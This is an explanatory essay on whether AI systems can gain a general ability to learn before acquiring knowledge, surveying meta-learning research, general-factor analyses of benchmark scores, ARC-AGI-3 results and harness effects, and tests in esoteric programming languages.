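*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers and about 7 million weights. It keeps the question *x*, its current answer *y* and working notes *z*, which are lists of numbers rather than words. The network updates the notes six times using all three, then uses the notes to update the answer. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Training corrects the network after every round, so it learns to improve whatever answer it already has.

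The model solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on about 1,000 examples. It also scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, beating several much larger language models at the time. The best language models have since scored far higher. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the model's paper won first place among that year's papers.

The model's history is modest evidence that simple designs can do well. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks working at different speeds, a design justified with arguments from neuroscience. ARC Prize tested the older model and found that the hierarchy raised its score only from 35.7% to 39%, while repeated rounds of correction raised it from 19% to 39%. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two networks with one and got better results. Doubling the number of layers lowered the Sudoku score to 79.5%, probably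 because a larger network overfits such a small set of examples. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites other researchers who did well with even simpler designs.

However, the designer still had to adapt the network to each puzzle. The version that scored 87% on Sudoku solved none of the large mazes. Another version used self-attention, which lets each part of the input draw on any other part, and solved 85% of the mazes but only 75% of the Sudokus.

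The figure of 1,000 examples also makes the learning look more efficient than it was. The training program created many variants of each puzzle, for example by rotating a grid or swapping its colours, and a person had to know that these changes leave the rule intact. For the ARC results, the model also answered many variants of each test puzzle and combined the answers by voting. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that this voting added about 11 percentage points to the score.

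The same analysis shows that the model has to train on a new ARC puzzle's example grids before it can solve the puzzle. Each puzzle has its own identifying code, and the model learns what the code means through this training. When the researchers replaced the code with a blank or random one, the model got every answer wrong.

ARC Prize also measured how much the older model gained from practice on other puzzles. It scored 31% when it trained only on the example grids from the test puzzles, and 41% when it could train on other puzzles too. The practice helped, but the model reached about three quarters of the higher score without it, and all the puzzles were of the same general kind.

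### When more tasks make learning worse

These systems usually start again for each new game or set of puzzles. An alternative is to keep the same network and give it one task after another. People get better at learning languages after their third or fourth, and a network might similarly get better at learning new tasks.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of simple tasks. In each task, it had to distinguish two kinds of photograph, such as two breeds of dog. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a much simpler model with no hidden layers.

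The network got worse at learning new tasks. This is different from the well-known problem of forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. Over time, many of the network's units stopped responding to any input, and its weights grew so large that further training had little effect. The researchers largely solved the problem by continually resetting a few of the units that contributed least.

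Earlier training can help, and a network trained on millions of photographs usually learns a new kind of photograph much faster. But the result shows that ordinary gradient descent has no general tendency to make a network better at learning as it trains. It reduces the error on the current task, regardless of how that affects the network's ability to learn the next one.

### Learning how to learn

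*Meta-learning* does reward this. An inner loop learns a task, and an outer loop changes how the inner loop learns. It is like a teacher who tries a method on hundreds of pupils in different subjects, sees how much each one has learned, and revises the method. If *φ* is the learning rule, the outer loop looks for the rule with the highest value of

*J*(*φ*) = E[*R*(*T*, *φ*)], averaged over tasks *T* drawn from a distribution *D*

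where *R*(*T*, *φ*) is the reward that a learner earns on task *T* when it learns by rule *φ*. The average includes the period in which it still knows nothing about the task, so a rule that learns faster gets a higher score. In the formal version in *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours*, the learner can find out which task it has been given only from what it observes and what earns reward.

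What the learner is good at depends heavily on the choice of *D*. If every task in *D* is a maze, the outer loop may produce a learner that is excellent at mazes but very poor at everything else. Researchers can check for this by testing the rule on tasks outside *D*.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) examines when a learner becomes general. The researchers made new tasks from pictures of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and labels differently each time. A network trained on only a few of these tasks memorised them. With thousands of tasks, memorising became impractical, and the network instead developed a way to learn from examples that also worked on other kinds of image, including clothes. This is encouraging for the order claim, because the scrambled pictures had lost most of their visual meaning. But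 sorting small images into categories is still a narrow kind of learning.

DeepMind used a much richer set of tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its adaptive agent, AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with about 10^40 possible tasks. In a typical task, the agent has to discover which objects turn into something useful when they touch. Its weights don't change during a test, so it learns by remembering its earlier attempts. For example, it might try two objects together, see that they disappear and avoid combining them next time. On hand-designed tasks it had never seen, AdA improved within a few minutes, about as fast as human players.

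AdA adapted better when the researchers gave it a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training tasks. It is probably the clearest example of an agent that got better at learning unfamiliar tasks. However, all the tests took place in XLand, so the agent already knew how to move, how objects behave there and what kinds of hidden rules to expect. It adapted to new tasks in a few minutes, but only after billions of steps of practice. Nobody showed that this practice would help AdA learn chess or programming faster.

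### A learning rule that a machine discovered

The outer loop can also produce a separate learning rule that other systems can use. Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced each weight in a network with a tiny network that learned how to change in response to errors. Schmidhuber's university, KAUST, says the resulting rules can learn kinds of problems that weren't part of meta-learning, and begin to rival backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change.

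As of 2022, reinforcement learning rules that started with little built-in structure had not beaten the best hand-designed ones, but DiscoRL later did. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which a *meta-network* takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network starts out random, so its first updates are useless. Hundreds of agents apply its updates in different games, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network in whatever direction would have made the agents more successful. The agents also make some predictions with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Some of these turned out to signal that large rewards were coming soon.

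The researchers learned one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and then used it unchanged to train new agents on two other collections of games. It did well on both, even though the agents saw different kinds of images and had different actions available. They learned a second rule, Disco103, from the Atari games and those two collections together. They then tested both rules on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across these tests, the two rules matched or beat many of the best human-designed algorithms.

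DiscoRL gives an agent a learning rule but no knowledge of any game. An agent that uses it to learn NetHack starts from random weights and knows nothing about Atari. So the experiment separates skill at learning from knowledge of particular tasks, which is part of what the hypothesis requires. But the rule doesn't reason about a game, and its advantage came from long experience with other games that also give frequent numerical rewards.

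A useful learning rule can also come from simpler games. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describes a rule learned entirely from toy environments, such as small grids with objects to collect, that went on to learn some Atari games fairly well. This is close to the order claim, because the grids contain almost no information about Atari. However, when the DiscoRL researchers used only simple grid worlds, the resulting rule was much worse at Atari than the one from real games, and Oh and colleagues report that adding more varied and complex environments kept improving it. An AI can apparently learn something general about learning from an abstract first stage that takes little compute, but so far a varied and difficult first stage has worked much better.

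Researchers also can't tell from a better score after a fixed amount of practice whether the saving is fixed or grows with training. They would have to compare the rules over a wide range of training lengths. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between ways of discovering rules.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

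The AI researcher Jeff Clune wants to automate the whole process. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes an *AI-generating algorithm* that would learn its architecture and learning rule, and create the environments in which it practised. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the parts of a mind one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually combine them. He lists dozens of possible parts and points out that some work well only with certain others.

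Clune's main argument comes from the history of machine learning. Researchers first wrote programs by hand to detect edges and textures in photographs, then let computers learn how to combine these features, and finally let them learn everything from the pixels. Each time, the learned version eventually did better than the handwritten one. Clune expects the same to happen to learning algorithms, and DiscoRL is some evidence that he was right about this part.

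Clune also cites evolution as proof that a very simple process can produce general intelligence. This is true, but evolution took billions of years and what he calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", with the whole Earth as its training environment. If simple algorithms produce intelligence only in a sufficiently rich world, the complexity is in the environment instead of the program. Clune thinks making good environments automatically is the hardest of the three parts and the one researchers understand least. XLand automated some of this by choosing tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, but people designed the world and the kinds of rule it could contain.

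Clune presents this as a research proposal. He thinks his approach is somewhat more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but recommends pursuing both. Even if his approach succeeded, it would support the idea that a simple algorithm can produce intelligence more than the idea that an AI can become intelligent before it learns any task, because the resulting AI would have become intelligent by learning an enormous number of tasks.

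### Current plans for a learner that starts with little

Several well-known researchers now want to build systems that depend much less on human data. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has presented a design called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. He wants designers to build in no knowledge of any particular world, because the world is too large and varied for them to anticipate what an agent will need. The agent should learn everything specific from its own experience and never stop learning.

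In OaK, an agent invents its own smaller problems. Suppose a robot that delivers parcels notices that open doors tend to matter. It sets itself the problem of opening a door and practises until it has a reliable way of doing so, which Sutton calls an *option*. It then learns what usually happens when it uses the option, such as how long it takes and where the robot ends up. Now it can plan a route from door to door instead of planning each movement of its wheels. It can also use what it has learned to notice more complicated features and set itself harder problems.

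If this worked, the agent would get better at learning, since each option would make later problems shorter. But most of the improvement would come from knowing more about its world, so OaK offers little support for the idea that reasoning can come before knowledge. Sutton has also said that OaK needs parts that don't yet work reliably, including a good way to invent new features and a network that can keep learning indefinitely, which the experiment with 2,000 tasks showed to be difficult.

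In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, argue that AI can't go far beyond human knowledge by imitating people, and that the best human data will soon run out. They say future agents should act in the world over months or years and learn from measurable results. For example, a health assistant could learn from someone's sleep and heart rate instead of from a person's opinion of its advice.

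Their main recent example is DeepMind's AlphaProof. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its combined score with a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard. AlphaProof was given about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through its own practice. This shows how far a system can go beyond its human data by learning from experience. However, AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, and a computer can automatically check a mathematical proof but not most health advice.

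Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to develop AI that learns mainly from its own experience. His record makes his plan more credible than most like it, but AlphaZero and AlphaProof both worked in domains with exact rules. As of early October 2026, the company doesn't appear to have published a system that learns this way across unrelated domains. OaK is also still a design, with some working parts.

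Ilya Sutskever's plan most closely resembles the employee who learns a new trade in two weeks. He told Patel in 2025 that he would rather build a superintelligence like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, than one that can already do every job, as people sometimes imagine. Copies of this learner could take different jobs and then combine what they had learned. He thinks this is possible because people generalise much better than current models. For instance, a teenager can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel.

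Sutskever said he had ideas about how to make machines learn like this but couldn't discuss them freely, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, doesn't appear to have published a method or a result since then. His example also doesn't settle whether a general ability to learn comes before learning any particular task, because a 15-year-old who learns to drive in ten hours has already spent 15 years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and what it feels like to be in a car.

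## How narrow are today's AI systems?

Many of these plans respond to the complaint that today's AI is narrow, which can mean several things. A system can lack *breadth*, meaning it does only a few tasks, as AlphaZero played only board games. It can be *uneven*, doing many tasks but some far worse than others. Or it can be *data-hungry*, needing a lot of practice for each new task, however many it has already mastered. The employee who learns a trade in two weeks lacks breadth on her first day, but she is not data-hungry.

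Leading models can now work across many fields. Google promotes Gemini 4 Argon, which it released widely in autumn 2026, for coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science. According to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*, it scored 68.9% on a test that weights industries by their share of the US economy. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are also general-purpose. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, settled a long-standing conjecture in graph theory and finished a Pokémon game, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Companies choose which successes to publicise, but a list of AlphaZero's successes could only have included board games.

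### Scores that rise together

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI much as psychologists do in people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and twelve tests. They found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, according to *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

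Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on one mathematics test, for example, predicts its rank on a test in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second mathematics test.

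A single dimension explains more of the variation in scores for some sets of tests and models than for others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it explained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% for 156 models on ten. In a more varied collection that Epoch AI analysed, it explained only about half, which is within the usual range for human intelligence tests.

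Not every pair of tests fits the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a test of short programming problems and a test of difficult academic knowledge. However, the paper includes pairs of tests that as few as five models had taken, so the low correlation could be due to chance.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common pattern to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 39 benchmarks in late 2025. A simple average would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and old tests become useless once every new model gets nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a solution similar to the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and a computer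 finds the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, and that *a* is 0.2 for both.

| Model's capability | Expected score on the easy benchmark | Expected score on the hard benchmark |
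|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |

If a new model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability is 150. Epoch AI can then compare it with an old model that took only the easy test.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in cleverness as going from 115 to 130. The size of each step on the index depends on the formula used to calculate it, so a straight line on a chart of the index doesn't show that intelligence is rising at a steady rate.

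The index also assumes a single dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index predicts individual scores well, which it would not do if that assumption were badly wrong. One number is therefore a good summary of how models score, though the reason may not be a single reasoning ability.

### Shared ability or shared spending

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why models that do well at some tasks tend to do well at others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability. Scores would look much the same in both worlds.

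Spending alone could produce the correlations if a model's score on each test were the sum of two parts. One part would depend on how much computing power and data its developer could afford, and the other would be specific to that test.

1. Budgets differ greatly between models, so the part that depends on budget has a variance of 3, while the part peculiar to each test has a variance of 1.
2. The total variance on each test is 4.
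3. Two tests have only the budget part in common, so their covariance is 3.
4. Their correlation is 3/4, or 0.75.

This is close to the real figure of 0.73, although the models in the example, like Thomson's imaginary people, have no general reasoning ability. The correlation arises because developers with more money bought more of everything. Among models with equal budgets, it would be zero.

Real models differ in ways that money and time would explain. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations when a dataset covers a long period. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (its weights). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70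 with the logarithm of that number. Size would then account for between a third and a half of the variation in these factors (the square of each correlation).

That doesn't prove that the world is contingent, because a larger network might do better at everything by reasoning better. Ilić and Gignac's best model also needed a separate factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, so a single factor didn't explain everything.

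Epoch AI found a hint of separate abilities in its own data. Models scored highly on the second-largest dimension, after the general one, if they were good at operating computers and completing long tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on multi-step coding tasks, and apparently this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the dimension was only borderline statistically significant, and the data end in 2025.

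A better test would be to give models a benchmark very unlike their training data and see whether the general dimension still predicted their scores. Outsiders can't easily do this because developers keep that data secret.

### Strong models with weak spots

The high correlations are consistent with the common experience of seeing a model solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, because correlations compare models with one another. If every model were bad at reading clocks, the best model overall could still be the best at reading clocks, and the correlations would remain high.

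In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol briefly held the record of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test using unfamiliar puzzle games. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called this score "scandalously bad and scandalously good", because it was far below what people could do but about 18 times the score of OpenAI's previous model. The same model was good enough at mathematics to work on open research problems.

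The leading models also have different strengths. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (November 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on an index of nine evaluations, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but came first in only four of them. It was behind Claude at programming and behind three other companies' models at office-style knowledge work.

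Uneven performance across tasks is, on its own, weak evidence against a general ability. A clever person who has never driven is a terrible driver, so the test of her general ability is how many lessons she needs.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this. Its 135 environments are small turn-based games on coloured grids, without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and use what they learned on one level to solve the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games leave out the cultural knowledge a language model normally relies on. In ARC Prize's tests, members of the public attempted about nine games in 90 minutes.

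The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *m*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*m*)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. People had solved every environment, though not everyone could necessarily solve them all.

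The Decoder reported that the best model when the test launched in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize planned to stop models after they took five times as many actions as the baseline. Under that rule, the lowest score for a finished level is 4%, so a model that scored 0.37% overall would have failed more than nine tenths of the test. Scores rose very quickly after the launch.

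| Model (2026) | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test on the public games |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the harness with OpenAI's context management, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions on average than the median person who finished the level, and it used fewer on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Much of the rise in scores therefore came from models understanding games that earlier models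 had failed completely, and less came from a steady fall in the practice they needed.

Newer models score at or near the maximum. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The models probably used each company's own context management, because the same list shows GPT-6 at 99.95%.

### What a model can remember between moves

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new screen, passes the model's action to the test and determines how much of the past the model can see. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when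 it gets too long.

OpenAI had shown why this matters with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model kept having to work out the game again. It could see its past moves and short notes, but the oldest ones disappeared once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

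Memory made even more difference to Astra. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness, 62.7%. The article also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

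A harness can also contain the answers more directly, in which case the score measures the intelligence of the harness's designers. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built for it, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize itself put as much human insight as it could into a harness in April 2026 and scored 95.3% on the public games.

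In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. By this standard, 99.9% is a legitimate measure of what Astra can do with its normal memory. The lower score shows that Astra is much worse at deciding for itself what to write down.

### Better learning or more practice

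Astra's notes suggest that it was learning the games as it played. It invented a compact notation for each one, recording the positions of objects, what the controls did and the next few moves. In a separate test that also let it run code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote a program to find routes, added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize keeps the games in its official test private, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised their solutions.

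But developers can prepare a model for a test without showing it the questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have had people label useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar games, or used reinforcement learning to reward exploration. There is no proof that it did either, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

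Witness, researcher Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought one would expect these results from training on that kind of game.

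Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one unusual game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. So Opus 5 probably became somewhat better at learning such games in general, with a larger improvement specific to games like ARC Prize's.

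The November scores also support this. On ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test with still grids, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Differences in size or memory settings may explain some of this gap, but being good at inferring rules from still pictures doesn't guarantee being good at discovering them through play. If both depend on one reasoning ability, discovering rules through play must also require something else.

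ARC Prize regards Astra as real progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim it is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance. A model that learns any such game in a few minutes could resemble AdA, which adapted quickly to new tasks within XLand after billions of practice steps there.

### How much data people and models need

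By Chollet's definition, a fair comparison includes all of a learner's experience, both before and during the test. Astra needed less experience of each game than most people, but it had far more experience beforehand.

A child may hear or read up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't normally publish figures for their leading models, but they are unlikely to train on much less text.

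This comparison somewhat understates what the models learn. A language model learns dozens of languages, as well as law, chemistry and programming, while a 13-year-old knows one or two languages and no profession. If Llama 3 had learned as much as 1,000 people with different backgrounds, it would have used about 110 times as many words as the 13-year-old for each person's worth of knowledge, which is still a large gap but a much smaller one.

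Children also learn from more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model has from text. However, most of that visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well without it. Children probably do learn from less data than language models, but how much less depends on what one counts.

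Efficiency during a task also costs money. Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or at least $139 per game, since the private test contains fewer than the full 135 environments. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, mostly for their time.

For many tasks outside the games, a model can learn what it needs from a few pages of instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though many people had written about the first version. When customers need a model to do a whole job reliably, developers often train it for that job. They build the practice environments that Sutskever described, such as a copy of an accounting program with a month's invoices to process and an automatic check of the final totals.

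Epoch AI considers heavy investment in specialised environments stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. If improving one ability improved everything, developers would have less reason to pay for a separate environment for each industry. But employers train even clever graduates, and a company might likewise buy environments for accounting even if practice in law had already made its model better at accounting. In the contingent world, models could still keep improving at everything as long as developers could pay for the data and computing power, but improving one ability would do little to improve the others.

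### Knowledge came first

Today's models gained their abilities in almost the opposite order from the one the hypothesis proposes. They first learned language and a huge number of facts from text, then became good at mathematics and programming through more targeted training. They became good at learning unfamiliar games only after that. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was working on research mathematics while failing most of ARC-AGI-3, even if its harness was part of the reason. Astra succeeded two months later, using algebra-like notes and, when it could run code, small programs. It seems to have learned new games partly by using skills it already had.

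AI has also contributed to AI research through such skills. Alberto reports that OpenAI said in a livestream that GPT-5.6 Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, meaning that Sol carried out the training that follows pretraining. It is unclear from this claim how much of the method people had already worked out. Google says that using Argon in its programming tool increased the code that AI agents submit by more than 35% and cut the number of changes engineers had to reverse by nearly a third. These figures are Google's own and cover software in general. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and neither company's claim shows that an AI found a better way for AIs to learn.

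Still, a model that has practised programming extensively can speed up the search for better learning algorithms, including the simple core that Byrnes thinks is missing, even if it can't learn every new trade in two weeks. It might therefore help produce an AI that reasons well before it knows much.

Today's models acquired knowledge before they learned to reason partly because developers had trillions of words of text and a training method that could use them, but no comparable method for teaching a network to reason without knowledge. The success of these models shows that this order can work, but it doesn't show that the order is necessary.

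## Can reasoning be separated from knowledge?

Some researchers think teaching models knowledge before reasoning was a mistake. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that starts by predicting text learns to reason in ways tied to that text, and that later training can't fully undo this. They propose training models to reason from the start, and first titled the paper *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*.

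### Rewards before text

Next-token prediction rewards a model for producing the right token, regardless of how it did so. Most text also records people's conclusions without the reasoning behind them. A model that keeps seeing "3 × 4 = 12" can memorise the answer, whereas one that sees "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" has a better chance of learning to multiply. Han and colleagues also describe a simple programming test. Python numbers list items from 0, and when asked for code that numbers them from 1, many models still start from 0, following the usual convention.

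Their plan has four parts.

1. Start with random weights and use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, such as logic games with randomly generated rules.
2. Begin with very few symbols, then gradually add more symbols and harder tasks.
3. Keep the network's middle layers, where they expect the reasoning to be, and retrain the layers that read and write symbols so that the network can handle language.
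4. Give the network a small context window and an external memory, and train it to look up what it needs and write down what it will need later.

The number of symbols matters because reinforcement learning can only reward a right answer that the model happens to produce. With a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^46 possible answers of ten tokens, and an untrained network would almost never produce the right one. With ten symbols, there are only 10^10 possible answers of that length. The small context window is meant to give the network fewer accidental patterns to learn.

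Han and colleagues haven't built this system, so their evidence comes from smaller experiments. In one, they trained several AI players of Go on a 9×9 board. One learned from rewards alone, as AlphaZero did. The others first imitated games by the top 100 players, and some of these then practised with rewards. During practice, the researchers penalised them for moving too far from what they had learned by imitation. Developers of language models often use this kind of penalty because a model might otherwise produce gibberish that happens to earn a high reward. The reward-only player won every game against a player that had only imitated, 66% of games against one that had also practised under a mild penalty, and 92% against one that had practised under a stricter penalty.

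The penalty therefore seems to explain much of the difference. Han and colleagues accept that both kinds of player could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training, but they argue that developers can't simply drop it for language models. That may be true, but the penalty's role makes the experiment weaker evidence against learning from people first.

The other experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to pick out a vector at right angles to a given one. The model began at 89% on the test questions, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%. When the researchers first trained it on bare answers and then used reinforcement learning, it got every training question right but fell to 80% on the test. It had stopped writing out its steps, so there was little reasoning left for the rewards to improve. This is a good reason not to train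 on bare answers, but it can't show that reasoning should come first, because the model that did best had learned from a huge amount of text before the experiment.

### Old problems in strange languages

Someone who understands sorting can sort in any notation once they know its rules. Han and colleagues tested whether language models could do this with Brainfuck and Befunge, two programming languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of cells and change the number in each. One way to print "hi" is to add 1 to a cell 104 times, print it, add 1 again and print it again, because 104 and 105 are the character codes for "h" and "i". Befunge programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any direction.

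The six models, all from 2024, could easily do the tasks in Python. Given the rules and some examples, they averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. Most of the successes in Brainfuck came from o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason through reinforcement learning. It printed two-letter words correctly about two thirds of the time and copied text correctly 95% of the time, but sorted a list correctly only 1% of the time. The other five models averaged about 3% across all the Brainfuck tests. In Befunge, o1 had no such lead over the others. Most models could print words after a few examples, but hardly any wrote a working program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

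These scores probably understate how well the models understood the rules, because a program with 103 plus signs instead of 104 fails completely.

Newer models did little better under similar conditions. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 problems in five such languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five languages, even with full documentation and up to five attempts with error messages. All the problems solved in these languages were among the 20 easiest. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by less than one percentage point.

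A few months later, the gap had largely closed for the best models, mainly because they could use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. The table combines the two papers' results for GPT-5.4 on the same 80 Brainfuck problems.

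| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 |
| Try up to five times, seeing the errors | 5 |
| Run code freely, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| Run code freely, and write programs that produce Brainfuck | 79 |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although it was almost as good as GPT-5.4 on a standard test of Python programming. So skill in a familiar language poorly predicted how well a model would do in a new one.

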